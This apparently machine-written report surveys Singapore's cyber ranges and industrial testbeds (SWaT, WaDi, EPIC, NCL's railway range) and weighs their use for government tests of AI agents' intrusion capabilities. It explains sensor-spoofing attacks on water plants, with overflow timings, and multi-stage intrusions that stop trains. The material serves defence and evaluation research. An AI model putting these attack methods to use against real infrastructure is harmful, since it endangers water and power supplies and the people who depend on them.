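# Singapore's government-funded cyber ranges and security testbeds, and their use for testing AI

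## Cyber ranges, industrial control systems and the agencies involved

Since 2015 the government of Singapore has funded facilities where people can attack computers and industrial machinery without harming anyone outside. The Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) has small working water and power plants, the National University of Singapore (NUS) runs networks of virtual machines for researchers, and the armed forces train their cyber defenders on their own range. A national defence exercise uses these facilities every year. Kong reported that in November 2026 the defenders faced hundreds of AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by running commands and using tools (*Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time*, 2026). Governments need facilities like these to measure how well such agents break into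 networks, and the newest models are mastering the ones governments already have. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest test network in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). No Singaporean agency has publicly offered its facilities for such tests, so their value to foreign testers has to be judged from public evidence.

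### Ranges, replicas and emulated networks

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or emulated machines in which people can attack and defend without causing harm outside it. In an exercise, the attackers are called the red team and the defenders the blue team. A testbed is a facility for repeatable experiments, and in Singapore it is often a small working replica of an industrial plant. The same replica can serve as both a range and a testbed. The organisers of an exercise may change the scenario halfway through if that helps the defenders learn, but an experimenter needs the same starting conditions every time, because otherwise a difference between two results may come from the range rather than the attacker.

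How well a facility meets that need depends largely on how much of its equipment is real. A physical testbed has actual pumps, pipes and controllers. *ICS-CTM2* (2022), a maturity model for industrial testbeds, rates physical testbeds highest for fidelity, or closeness to the real system, but notes that they are usually expensive and take a long time to develop. They are also awkward to reset. After an attack overfills a tank, someone has to drain it, check the equipment for damage and reload the controllers before the next attempt. The plant can also host only one attempt at a time.

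An emulated network consists of virtual machines, which are software copies of computers that run real operating systems and programs. These programs have the same security flaws as they would on a physical machine, and an attacker's tools work on them in much the same way. The operators can save the whole network in a known state, restore it within minutes and run many copies side by side. However, *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) describes virtual testbeds as a low-cost solution in which physical processes are hard to reproduce accurately.

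Pure simulation replaces the machines with a model that calculates what they would do. *Towards Flexible Security Testing of OT Devices* (2020) lists typical tools, among them OMNeT++ for network traffic and Matlab for physical processes, and calls software simulation an easy and reusable way to build a testbed. It costs little and restarts at once. But a computer that exists only as equations has no operating system to break into, so an attack on it can do only what the modeller has provided for. That is a serious defect when the point of the test is to find out what an AI agent will think of. (Journalists and testers often say "simulated" of networks that are emulated in the sense used here.)

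Many facilities mix the approaches. The 2021 survey classifies a virtual testbed as hybrid if it contains at least one real industrial device, such as a controller or a sensor, but notes that the distinction is not always clear. A hybrid is cheaper and easier to expand than a full replica, but less faithful to the real system. Even a testbed with real hardware may not reproduce a complete plant. According to *ICSSIM* (2022), which presents a framework for building simulated control systems, most existing testbeds include only the parts that a particular experiment required.

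### How a control system works, and how attackers abuse it

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that control physical processes such as pumping water or switching power. Its basic unit is the control loop. In a tank that should stay between 50 and 80 per cent full, for example, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or breakers by fixed rules. The PLC starts the inlet pump when the level drops below 50 per cent and stops it at 80. It reads its inputs, applies the rules and sets its outputs in a repeating cycle, typically many times a second. The pump changes the water level, and the sensor's next reading feeds that change back to the PLC.

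The layer above the PLC is an operator screen, called a human-machine interface. It displays the readings and lets a person change the limits or switch the pump by hand. A real plant has many such loops, and they depend on one another because the water leaving one tank supplies the next.

Someone who breaks into an office network usually wants to steal information or lock it up for ransom. An attacker in an OT network targets the physical process. They may send the pump a false command, rewrite the rules in the PLC, or falsify the sensor reading without touching either. If the reading stays at 40 per cent while the tank is full, the PLC keeps the pump running, as its rules require, and the operator's screen also shows 40 per cent. Defenders who look only for malicious software may miss this, so they also have to check whether the readings are physically plausible.

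Attacks on industrial control systems also cause different damage from attacks on office computers. The defence ministry's *Digital and Intelligence Service takes part in first cyber defence exercise* describes a 2022 exercise in which the red team's attacks included poisoning a water treatment plant, stopping the distribution of water and cutting the power supply. An office can disconnect its computers and restore the files from a backup, but a water utility cannot recall water it has already sent out, and it may be unable to switch off a suspect controller without cutting off its customers.

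The attacker has extra work as well. Industrial equipment has its own communication protocols, and an intruder who wants a particular physical effect has to understand the plant. The way in often leads through ordinary office machines. Britain's AI Security Institute ran into this in April 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish an OT range called Cooling Tower. In AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the testers warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking OT, because it had got stuck in the office-network part of the range. A later version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, as the institute reported the next month in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

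### What an AI intrusion test measures

In an AI intrusion test, the testers place an AI agent on a range, give it a goal and count the steps of the attack it completes. The British range The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the agent starts with access to the network. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and a full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85. In the April test, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and reached the end three times.

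Testing a model involves repeated runs, because the same model can succeed on one run and stall on the next. Doing ten runs takes far less work on an emulated network than on a physical water plant.

The score also depends on what the range leaves out. The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so the institute declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy, the range that the two OpenAI models solved, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures their capabilities, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. In April the institute had listed active monitoring and real-time incident response among the features it wanted in future ranges. For a foreign tester, the main attraction of Singapore's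 exercises is that they already combine human defenders, who respond to attacks as they happen, with some real machinery for them to defend.

### Who does what in Singapore

The Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) and the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS), which became the fourth service of the Singapore Armed Forces in October 2022, handle the military side. MINDEF's *Cyber Defence Test and Experimentation Centre (CyTEC) and Sectoral Cyber Defence Teams* (2026) describes how the armed forces put their cybersecurity units under a single Defence Cyber Command in 2025. CyTEC, their cyber range, has been open since 2015. DIS is also forming teams of regulars and national servicemen for individual civilian sectors.

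The civilian counterpart is the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), the regulator and national coordinator, founded in 2015. It is formally part of the Prime Minister's Office, but the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) manages it. CSA's chief executive also holds the statutory office of Commissioner of Cybersecurity. MDDI's *Retirement and Appointment of Chief Executive of Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026) announced that Gwenda Fong would succeed David Koh, who had led the agency from the start, in both posts from 1 July 2026. DIS and CSA signed a joint operations agreement in November 2022, according to MINDEF's *National Agencies Tackle Cyber Threats at Inaugural Cyber Defence Exercise* (2022). Together they run the annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX).

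Other agencies deal with AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media, also publishes tools for testing AI. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reported that IMDA launched a starter kit in October to help organisations test AI agents for safety and reliability. Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) represents the country in the international network of government AI testing bodies. A foreign government with an AI model to test would naturally turn to these two, but neither runs the plants or the military range.

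Universities run the research facilities. iTrust, a centre at SUTD, operates the plant replicas, and the National Cybersecurity R&D Laboratory (NCL) at NUS runs the emulated networks. The National Research Foundation (NRF), a government funder of science, has paid for much of this work.

### The systems that the law protects

Singapore's exercises revolve around a legal category, critical information infrastructure (CII). The definition is in section 7 of the Cybersecurity Act, which Singapore Statutes Online's *Cybersecurity Act 2018* (2018) gives in its current form. The Commissioner may designate a computer or computer system as CII if an essential service needs it for continuous delivery and if its loss or compromise would have a debilitating effect on the availability of that service in Singapore. The definition of a computer system expressly covers OT, down to the PLC. The essential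 services fall into 11 sectors:

- energy
- water
- banking and finance
- healthcare
- land transport
- maritime
- aviation
- government
- info-communications
- media
- security and emergency services

Critical information infrastructure (CII) means particular systems, not whole companies or sectors. A power company may own one designated control system and hundreds of other computers that the CII rules do not cover. Each designation lasts five years unless the Commissioner withdraws or extends it. Owners must arrange an audit at least every two years and a risk assessment every year. Amendments in force since 31 October 2025 also let the Commissioner designate a system that is wholly abroad if its owner is in Singapore. *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (Lee, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government responded to AI threats by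 making every board member of a CII owner accountable for cybersecurity.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) explains in *Cybersecurity Act*, a set of answers to common questions, that the list of designated systems and their owners is secret. Secrecy makes sense for defence, but it limits what an outsider can conclude from a test. An outside researcher can judge whether a replica of a water plant resembles water plants in general, but only insiders can check whether it resembles the systems that Singapore has designated.

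### Where the money came from

Public funding for this research began with the National Cybersecurity R&D Programme, a S$130 million plan that the government unveiled in October 2013 (The Straits Times, 2014). A year later, the NRF awarded the first grants to seven projects, chosen from more than 20 proposals, in fields such as digital forensics, mobile security and cloud data security. The grants totalled S$42 million over two to five years, almost a third of the programme's budget (CNA, 2014).

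In 2016 the government added S$60 million, bringing the total to S$190 million for 2013 to 2020. Some of the public money went into facilities. The government committed S$8 million to the laboratory at NUS, and the defence ministry (MINDEF) and the NRF jointly funded a water treatment replica at SUTD. OpenGov Asia also lists MINDEF as one of the programme's eight coordinating bodies, along with the NRF, CSA, IMDA and the home affairs ministry.

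CSA has since taken the lead on the programme, which the NRF's overview, *Smart Nation and Digital Economy*, now lists under that agency. In 2023 CSA set up an office at Nanyang Technological University, with S$62 million over four years, to manage grants and turn prototypes into products (CSA, *CSA Establishes CyberSG R&D Programme Office*, 2023). A further round in November 2025 gave about S$16 million to 18 projects (CSA, *18 Projects Awarded a Total of $16 million in Funding*, 2025). The office also coordinates iTrust's and NCL's research, so the agency that regulates Singapore's real water and power systems is involved in work on their replicas.

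## The water and power replicas at SUTD, from 2015

iTrust built its three main plants in quick succession. It opened a water treatment plant in March 2015, a water distribution network in July 2016 and an electric power system in May 2017. iTrust's *A one-of-a-kind garden of testbeds* places its testbeds on a single floor of the SUTD campus. The national water agency, PUB, advised on the two water plants, and the Energy Market Authority advised on the power system.

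MINDEF and the NRF funded the treatment plant. MINDEF later shared the cost of the power system with the International Design Centre, which SUTD runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The centre also funded the distribution network. iTrust's descriptions of the plants don't include construction costs.

### Six stages of water treatment

Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) purifies about 19 litres of water a minute, or some 27,000 litres in a day of continuous running. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes the process, and Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017), in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, list every sensor, pump and valve. The plant has six stages, each with its own PLC:

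1. **Raw water.** Water enters a storage tank through a motorised valve. One sensor measures the inflow and another the level in the tank. A pump, with a second one on standby, sends the water on.
2. **Chemical dosing.** Analysers measure the water's conductivity, acidity and oxidising strength. Dosing pumps add salt, hydrochloric acid or the disinfectant sodium hypochlorite.
3. **Ultrafiltration.** Membranes hold back particles larger than 0.1 micrometres, including bacteria. A sensor measures the pressure difference across them, which governs when the plant washes them.
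4. **Dechlorination.** Ultraviolet lamps destroy the remaining chlorine, which would otherwise damage the membranes in the next stage.
5. **Reverse osmosis.** A pump forces the water through finer membranes. Clean water comes out on one side, and a stream of rejected water carries the impurities away.
6. **Storage and backwash.** Two tanks hold the clean and the rejected water. The plant washes its ultrafiltration membranes with the rejected water, and it can return the clean water to the first tank.

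Goh and colleagues list 51 devices in SWaT, with one level sensor evidently mislabelled as an actuator. With that corrected, the list has 25 sensors and 26 actuators (the pumps, valves and lamps that act on the water). Nine sensors measure flow, nine measure water chemistry, four measure pressure and three measure tank levels. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) counts five storage tanks, so the list leaves out the level sensors of two of them.

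The stages depend on one another through their controllers as well as their pipes. According to MiniCPS's *SWaT tutorial*, a guide to a software model of the first stage, PLC 1 controls its stage by reading the level in its own tank, then requesting a flow reading from PLC 2 and the level of the ultrafiltration tank from PLC 3. A false level reading from the third stage can therefore start or stop equipment in the first, even if the attacker has touched nothing there.

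SWaT's network follows the Purdue model, a common scheme for dividing industrial networks into layers. At Level 0, a ring network carries readings and commands between the PLCs and their sensors and actuators. At Level 1, a star-shaped network links the six PLCs to a supervisory workstation, where an operator can monitor the whole plant and override the controllers. A server called the historian logs the readings. The PLCs are Allen-Bradley models that communicate over EtherNet/IP, an industrial protocol. Manual switches let researchers change the links from wired to wireless.

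The effect of an attack depends on where in this network the attacker interferes. A false reading inserted at Level 0 reaches the PLC and everything above it. If the attacker alters only the traffic on its way to the operator's screen, the PLC still controls the process correctly, but the operator no longer sees the true state of the process.

### Water distribution and electric power

Water Distribution (WaDi) replicates a town's water supply network, whereas SWaT replicates a treatment plant. Teo Chin Hock, CSA's deputy chief executive, launched WaDi on 26 July 2016, during a week of events that included an attack-and-defence contest on SWaT (CSA, 2016). WaDi moves about 38 litres of water a minute, twice SWaT's rate.

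iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* divides it into three stages. Two raw water tanks take in water from PUB's mains or from SWaT. The water then goes up to two elevated reservoirs, which supply six consumer tanks by gravity or with the help of booster pumps. When a consumer tank is full, it drains into a return tank, and the water goes round again. Researchers can also stage physical attacks, such as a leak, an injection of chemicals or a water hammer, a pressure surge that can damage pipes.

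WaDi's control equipment is more varied than SWaT's, since a distribution network covers long distances and is partly outside secured premises. WaDi has both PLCs and remote terminal units, which are controllers for outlying sites. It uses the Modbus protocol as well as EtherNet/IP, and some of its wireless links run over a mobile phone band. The operator's screens are in a separate control room.

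Electric Power and Intelligent Control (EPIC) is a small power grid. The grid has four stages, according to iTrust's *Electric Power and Intelligent Control (EPIC)*: generation, transmission, a micro-grid and a "smart home". Power comes from the university's supply, two motor-driven generators, 110 solar cells on the roof and batteries. A transformer raises the voltage before the power reaches the smart home, where the consumers include adjustable loads, a motor and the two water plants.

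PLCs made by the German company WAGO open and close EPIC's circuit breakers. The equipment communicates through IEC 61850, an international standard for electrical substations, over fibre-optic rings that keep carrying messages if one link fails. An attacker who knew only SWaT's protocols would have to learn different ones to attack EPIC.

### How a failure can spread

Two physical links join the plants. An upgrade by iTrust lets EPIC power SWaT and WaDi at the same time, and SWaT can send its purified water to WaDi in what iTrust calls cross-over mode. iTrust planned such connections early. Before the later plants opened, its staff told OpenGov Asia that designers of industrial systems rarely considered how an attack on one system might affect another.

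If an attacker opened the breaker through which EPIC powers both water plants, SWaT's pumps would stop and it would produce no more clean water. WaDi would lose its booster pumps and its supply from SWaT at the same time, but its elevated reservoirs might keep feeding the consumer tanks by gravity until they ran low. Consumers could therefore lose their water well after the attack on EPIC. A defender watching only WaDi would see the reservoirs falling but no sign of an intruder.

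The public recordings show that the links work in normal operation. iTrust's *Electric Power and Intelligent Control (EPIC)* describes data from eight 30-minute runs. EPIC powered SWaT in one run and both water plants in another. In December 2023, iTrust ran SWaT and WaDi for 105 hours, the last 100 in cross-over mode. Neither recording includes an attack, so measuring how a failure spreads requires a new experiment on the plants.

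### A false tank level, worked through

Physics limits how quickly an attack on a water plant can do damage. For a tank with straight sides, the calculation is short:

*change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ area of the tank*

*Evaluating Cascading Impact of Attacks on Resilience of Industrial Control Systems* (Hau, Castellanos and Zhou, 2020) models a tank's real state separately from the state reported to its controller, because a false reading makes the two differ. It measures resilience partly by how long the plant takes to reach a critical state, such as an overflow.

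Goh and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind in December 2015. They tried to make SWaT's first tank overflow by shutting off its outlet pump and holding its level reading at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes. The water level in a SWaT tank normally stays between about 500 and 800 millimetres, and the tank overflows at about 1,100.

Neither iTrust's description nor the paper by Goh and colleagues gives the tank's area, so this example assumes one square metre. Each litre of water then raises the level by one millimetre. The example also assumes that the true level was 700 millimetres at the start, and that water flowed in at 19 litres a minute, the plant's rated output, with no outflow.

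| Minutes since the attack began | Real level (mm) | Reported level (mm) | Gap (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| 5 | 795 | 700 | 95 |
| 12 | 928 | 700 | 228 |
| 21 | 1,099 | 700 | 399 |

The PLC should close the inlet when the level reaches 800 millimetres, a little over five minutes into the attack. Because the reading stays at 700, the inlet remains open and the tank overflows after 21 minutes. On these assumptions, the water would have been about 170 millimetres below the brim when the 12-minute attack ended.

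A tank with twice the area would take twice as long. The real inflow is probably higher than 19 litres a minute, because the plant discards some water during reverse osmosis and the inlet is not always open. That would shorten the time. If the outlet pump had kept removing water as fast as the inlet supplied it, the level would not have changed.

A detector can make the same calculation from the flow meters. In this example it predicts a rise of about 1.6 millimetres every five seconds, but the level sensor reports no rise. A gap that small could be noise, but if the detector adds up the gaps, they total 19 millimetres after one minute and 95 after five, while the tank is still safe.

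The operator has to choose how large a gap should raise an alarm. A tight limit produces false alarms whenever the water is turbulent, but loosening it lets larger manipulations go undetected. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses SWaT's own records to set each limit at 1.5 times the gap that normal operation exceeds only once in a thousand readings. The study used these physical rules to reject faked training data when water plants train a shared detector.

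The rules required a tank's level to match the flows in and out, and a pump that was off to pass no water. One recorded attack broke the tank rule by lowering the ultrafiltration tank's level reading by a millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. Five rules caught 12 of the 35 attacks that Nijsse and colleagues identified in the SWaT record, and nine rules caught 20. The rules missed attacks that changed something no meter measured or that stayed within normal noise.

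*Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System* (2019) describes an attack on WaDi in which a false reading made the controller treat a raw water tank as almost empty. The controller opened the inlet and stopped sending water onwards. The tank overflowed, while the part of the network that supplies consumers fell from 50 to 35 per cent of its capacity and then stopped delivering. The researchers could still estimate the tank's real level from the flows. But when Nijsse and colleagues searched the WaDi record automatically for relationships between flows and tank levels, they found no reliable balance for any tank, because the plant does not meter what consumers draw. Their rules caught only 3 of 14 attacks there.

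### The public record of SWaT under attack

Most researchers know SWaT only through a dataset recorded there. In December 2015 iTrust ran the plant continuously for 11 days, seven without attacks and four with them. Goh and colleagues started with empty tanks, captured the network traffic, and logged all 51 devices once a second, which gave 946,722 samples. They report 36 attacks, 26 of them on a single sensor or actuator and the rest on several at once.

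In their attacks, Goh and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already got into the network, and they altered the messages that carried sensor values to the PLCs. The recording can therefore help to test whether a detector picks up tampering with the process, but it can't show how hard it is to break in, which is the main thing an AI intrusion test measures.

iTrust gives the data to researchers on request. Under iTrust's *Terms of usage of datasets*, they agree to let it publish their names and not to pass the files on. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* judged in 2021 that SWaT was probably the dataset researchers used most to try out intrusion detectors. It has remained popular. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) still calls it a widely used benchmark, and *DKD-KAN* (2026), which presents a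 lightweight detector, notes that researchers mostly choose the 2015 version over later ones.

### Criticisms of the benchmark

*Position* (2024), a critique of research on detecting anomalies in time series, advises researchers to stop using SWaT as a benchmark because it is flawed and unreliable. It cites a personal message from the data-mining researcher Eamonn Keogh and a 2023 paper by Wagner and colleagues. Even so, it reports its own results on SWaT. Other researchers have described the problems in more detail.

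*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found that one attack in the data lasted 598 minutes, while each of the others lasted less than 30. *DKD-KAN* counts 54,621 attack samples. At one sample a second, the long attack makes up about two-thirds of them, so a detector that finds it can get a high score while missing most of the other attacks.

The results of Nijsse and colleagues illustrate this. When they went from five rules to nine, the number of attacks they caught rose from 12 to 20, but those attacks' share of all attack samples rose from 10 to 82 per cent, because the larger set caught the long attack. They had loosened their search for rules after the smaller set missed that attack, so the improvement came partly from knowing the test in advance.

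The problem is worse under a popular scoring method that, as *Position* explains, credits a detector with a whole attack if it flags a single moment of it. A program that raised an alarm at random once every thousand seconds would almost certainly flag some moment of the ten-hour attack and get credit for all ten hours. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* cites earlier work in which the ranking of detectors changed substantially with the metric used.

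Attacks are also far more common in the data than in a working plant, making up about 12 per cent of the samples in the attack file. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) concludes that SWaT and WaDi share the flaws of other popular datasets, including unrealistic density and uncertain labels. A high density of attacks makes a detector that raises many alarms look better than it is, because more of its alarms turn out to be right. In a utility that goes years without an attack, nearly all the alarms from the same detector would be false.

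The plant also changed during the recording. Nijsse and colleagues found that, between the quiet days and the attack days, some chemical sensors drifted by up to 18 times their normal spread as reagents ran low and probes became dirty. A detector can easily mistake that drift for an attack. Their detector at first scored 0.27 on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attack samples found. After they removed those sensors and fixed a scaling fault, it scored 0.76.

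The labels also contain errors, though some matter little. The 2021 evaluation found one attack whose start and end matched no entry in the official list. Inoue (2021), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, corrected an earlier paper because 37 of 449,919 labels contained a stray space, so the software had not counted those samples as attacks. The correction raised one detector's F1 score only from 0.796 to 0.800.

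Sources disagree even on the number of attacks. The dataset notes in iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* list 41, while Goh and colleagues list 36. Nijsse and colleagues counted each unbroken run of attack labels as one attack and got 35. Anyone comparing two papers by the number of attacks detected has to check which count each paper used.

iTrust has corrected and extended the data several times. In 2018 it issued a version of the normal record without the first 30 minutes, when the plant had been draining a tank. The notes in iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describe a similar revision of the WaDi data, which covers 16 days, 123 sensors and actuators and 15 attacks. There iTrust removed readings from periods when the plant was unstable, added labels and corrected the dates of the attacks.

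Newer recordings have not replaced the original, perhaps because the 2019 sets are short and the long joint run with WaDi in 2023 has no attacks. The July 2019 set has six attacks in one hour. The December 2019 set is just as short but more useful for studying intrusions, because it records malware on the engineering workstation stealing data from the historian and disrupting the process. iTrust's *Summary of available datasets* also lists two SWaT sets from February and March 2026.

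Most of these criticisms concern one recording from 2015 and don't make the plant less useful. A team with access to SWaT can run attacks of equal length, allow time for recovery between them and label them properly. But *SWaT* (2016), in which Mathur and Tippenhauer presented the testbed, acknowledges limitations in the plant's design that made attacks hard to detect in some experiments.

### What the replicas add, and what they leave out

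Dirty probes, failed sensors and the time water takes to settle make the SWaT data awkward, but they also make the plant worth having. During the joint run in 2023, iTrust had to set the flow to one WaDi consumer tank to zero because the tank had a faulty sensor. In the MiniCPS model, by contrast, a pump's flow is constant and can change instantly.

Real equipment also takes time to settle and refill. SWaT needed nearly two hours to settle after the 12-minute attack on the first tank. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports a long recovery after a 20-minute attack meant to drain that tank. The first tank took about five hours to fill from empty, and the tanks of the third and fourth stages took about six. These delays show defenders how long an attack can hurt a plant after it ends.

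iTrust has a software twin of SWaT for work that does not need real water. iTrust (2022) reported that the latest version imitated all six stages and would serve in an international exercise that year. Users can attack it by changing the network traffic or by acting directly on pumps and valves. The real plant remains useful for checking whether an attack that works in software has the same effect on water.

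The replicas are much smaller and simpler than a national utility. SWaT has six main controllers, while a large water company can have more than a hundred. WaDi uses six consumer tanks to represent a population, and it lacks the kilometres of pipe that run under streets. No one depends on its water, so its operators can shut it down at the first sign of trouble. A utility has to consider its customers' needs before shutting down, and it may have to defend equipment of many ages that different contractors installed.

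Public documentation creates a different problem for testing AI. Goh and colleagues have published the name and function of all 51 devices in SWaT, MiniCPS explains part of the control logic, and iTrust distributes lists of the physical rules that govern the plant. Some of this may be in an AI model's training data. If the model then manipulated SWaT successfully, a tester could not easily tell whether it had worked out how the plant operates or was recalling published details.

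iTrust lets researchers load their own code into the controllers, so testers could make what an agent remembers about the plant less useful by renaming the devices, moving the control limits or changing the order in which the pumps run. The tanks and pipes would stay where they are, but the agent would have to find out how this version of the plant behaves.

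## Emulated networks and newer sector replicas, from 2017

The National Cybersecurity R&D Laboratory (NCL) at NUS provides researchers with virtual machines, whereas iTrust provides physical equipment such as pumps and pipes. CSA (2022) dates NCL's founding to 2015, but the university formally launched it on 21 February 2017. *New S$8.4m cyber security lab in NUS to boost capabilities* (Siew, 2017) reported that the NRF funded the S$8.4 million laboratory, which could emulate more than 1,000 computers in a large attack. That scale suits research on denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of machines flood a target with traffic. NUS planned to triple the capacity by the end of 2017, and it opened the laboratory to companies and students as well as academic researchers.

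More recent descriptions count servers instead of emulated computers. CSA put the cluster at 300 nodes in 2022, and NCL (2024) puts it at more than 300. A node is normally one physical server, which can run many virtual machines, so neither figure shows directly whether the planned expansion took place. One of NCL's demonstrations runs 11 small virtual machines on a single host. At that density, 300 nodes would hold about 3,300 virtual machines, roughly the tripled target, but fewer would fit if they were larger.

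Researchers can also use graphics processors, or whole servers without a virtualisation layer. For security work, NCL offers prepared environments that replay known attacks. An NCL grant supported related work at the Advanced Digital Sciences Center, a research centre that the University of Illinois set up in Singapore. IARCS's *ADSC creates platform for cybersecurity research* describes the centre's plan to lure real attackers to a decoy system, record what they do and build a tool for range users to reproduce the attacks.

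### Setting up an experiment and running it again

A user can run much of an NCL experiment from a web browser. NCL (2022) gives the steps for a demonstration called OctoBot, which fills a network with ordinary web traffic that can hide an attack. The user logs in, picks the experiment from a list and opens the desktop of its host machine. The network already has a web server, a monitoring server, a controller and ten worker machines.

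A specification file sets how many simulated users there are and what they do. At first, only two are active, and visits to the web server climb slowly. The operator then changes the number to 100 and applies the updated file, and the controller starts the additional users without anyone rebuilding the network.

OctoBot runs on DETER, testbed software that American researchers developed for security experiments. Other environments run on OpenStack, an open-source system for managing virtual machines. NCL (2022) describes one of these, a small simulated power grid on three machines. The first calculates the flow of electricity, the second imitates a PLC, and the third provides the operator's screen. The grid has two generators, 20 buses (the points where lines meet) and 16 sensors. A few minutes after the user starts the simulation, some readings turn red because a scripted attack has begun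 to falsify the sensor data.

The two guides don't cover resetting, but the software makes it simple. OpenStack can save a virtual machine as an image and start new ones from it. OctoBot's machines run under Vagrant, a tool that builds virtual machines from a text file, so a user who breaks them can delete and rebuild them. A user can also get a second emulated grid by starting three more machines, whereas iTrust would have to build a second EPIC.

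At its launch, NCL promised datasets that researchers could use to check their ideas, and it now lists five in an online repository. The laboratory's best-documented recordings come from a railway simulated entirely in software.

### The railway range

Yusof, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe this railway and two attacks on it in *Signals and Symptoms*. They built it at NUS because operators rarely share records of real attacks, and staging one on a working line is too risky. The range has four networks. The corporate network contains the workstations, web server and business programs of a railway's offices. The supervisory network contains the operators' screens, the maintenance computers and a historian like SWaT's. The production network contains the controllers. On the fourth network, a program simulates ten trains moving along four tracks and calculates what the trackside sensors would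 register.

The control loop is the same as in a water tank, except that the simulation supplies the sensor signals and carries out the controllers' commands. The controllers are also programs. PLCs manage the signals, junctions, power rail and collision avoidance, while remote terminal units collect each train's speed, throttle, braking, voltage and motor current.

The range uses fixed-block signalling, a traditional method that divides the track into sections and lets only one train into each at a time. *OT Railway System Development* (Liu, 2024) describes how this works in the simulation. When a train passes the sensor at the start of a block, the controller turns the signal there red until the train reaches the sensor at the start of the next block. The program that moves the trains checks the colour of the picture 50 pixels ahead of each train and brakes the train if it finds red. At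 a junction, the controller holds back trains on the crossing line until the first train has cleared it. Operators at headquarters can override the signals in an emergency.

*Simulating Simple Railway Station Train Dock and Depart Auto-Control System* (Liu, 2025) describes a simulation of 22 stations on three lines. One PLC controls the entrance and exit signals, a second controls the platform doors and departures, and a third controls the emergency stop, which cuts the power and turns the signals red. After an emergency stop, someone has to restart all three PLCs. Each station generates a random number of waiting passengers, and the more there are, the longer the train stays.

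### From an email to a stopped train

In the first attack, an insider downloads a spying program disguised as a software update, and it spreads to other staff through internal email. The program sends passwords, keystrokes and screenshots to the attacker's server. It then copies a second program onto the machine that acts as the PLC and runs it. The second program reads the PLC's data to choose its targets and keeps sending false commands over Modbus, a protocol that WaDi also uses. The PLC disables collision avoidance and cuts the power to one train, which crashes. Yusof and colleagues took the methods from Dragonfly and Allanite, two hacking groups known for intrusions into industrial systems.

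The second attack draws on the group Sandworm's 2015 attack on a power grid. To stage it, Yusof and colleagues connected a simulated grid to the railway. The attacker has no inside help this time and starts with a flaw in the railway's web application, which does not properly check uploaded images. Through this flaw, the attacker gets a password for the company's file-sharing server and leaves another spying program there, disguised as a Zoom installer. When an employee runs it, the attacker moves from that computer through the network to an engineer's PC and then to a supervisory workstation, which can reach the remote terminal unit that measures the grid's voltage and current.

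The last stage resembles the false tank level at SWaT. A script repeatedly overwrites the terminal unit's memory with false readings. The supervisory system registers a fault and orders a circuit breaker to open to protect the transformer. The PLC opens the breaker, and the trains lose power without the attacker ever sending the breaker a command.

Yusof and colleagues planned both attacks to a timetable, using methods from published reports on past intrusions. They specified every network, machine and action, down to the minute at which the attacker searches for a file of passwords. *Cluster User Emulation System* (Liu, 2024) presents a program that carries out the actions and can replay them. The program also imitates the daily work of railway staff, including a train driver, a safety officer and an IT engineer, so that an investigator has to separate the attacker's traces from ordinary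 activity.

### What the railway recordings contain

Yusof and colleagues designed the attacks for a large international exercise run by a European cyber defence centre. NCL reports using the railway range to prepare evidence and puzzles for the digital forensics part of Locked Shields 2024, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia held that April. The traffic from the first attack dates from 3 and 4 April 2024, less than three weeks before the exercise began.

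The data therefore suit a forensic investigator. They consist of copies of computers' disks and working memory, captured network traffic, and logs. For each type, Yusof and colleagues give the archived size and the minimum number of indicators, which are traces of the attack such as a malicious file or a suspicious connection.

| Evidence | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Disk image | 19.63 GB, 2 indicators | None |
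| Memory images | 7.00 GB, 13 indicators | 4.64 GB, 14 indicators |
| Network traffic | 2.13 GB, 14 indicators | 967 MB, 8 indicators |
| System logs | None | 353 KB, 6 indicators |

Videos show what happened to the trains and the grid, and the data include keys for decrypting the messages to the attacker's server.

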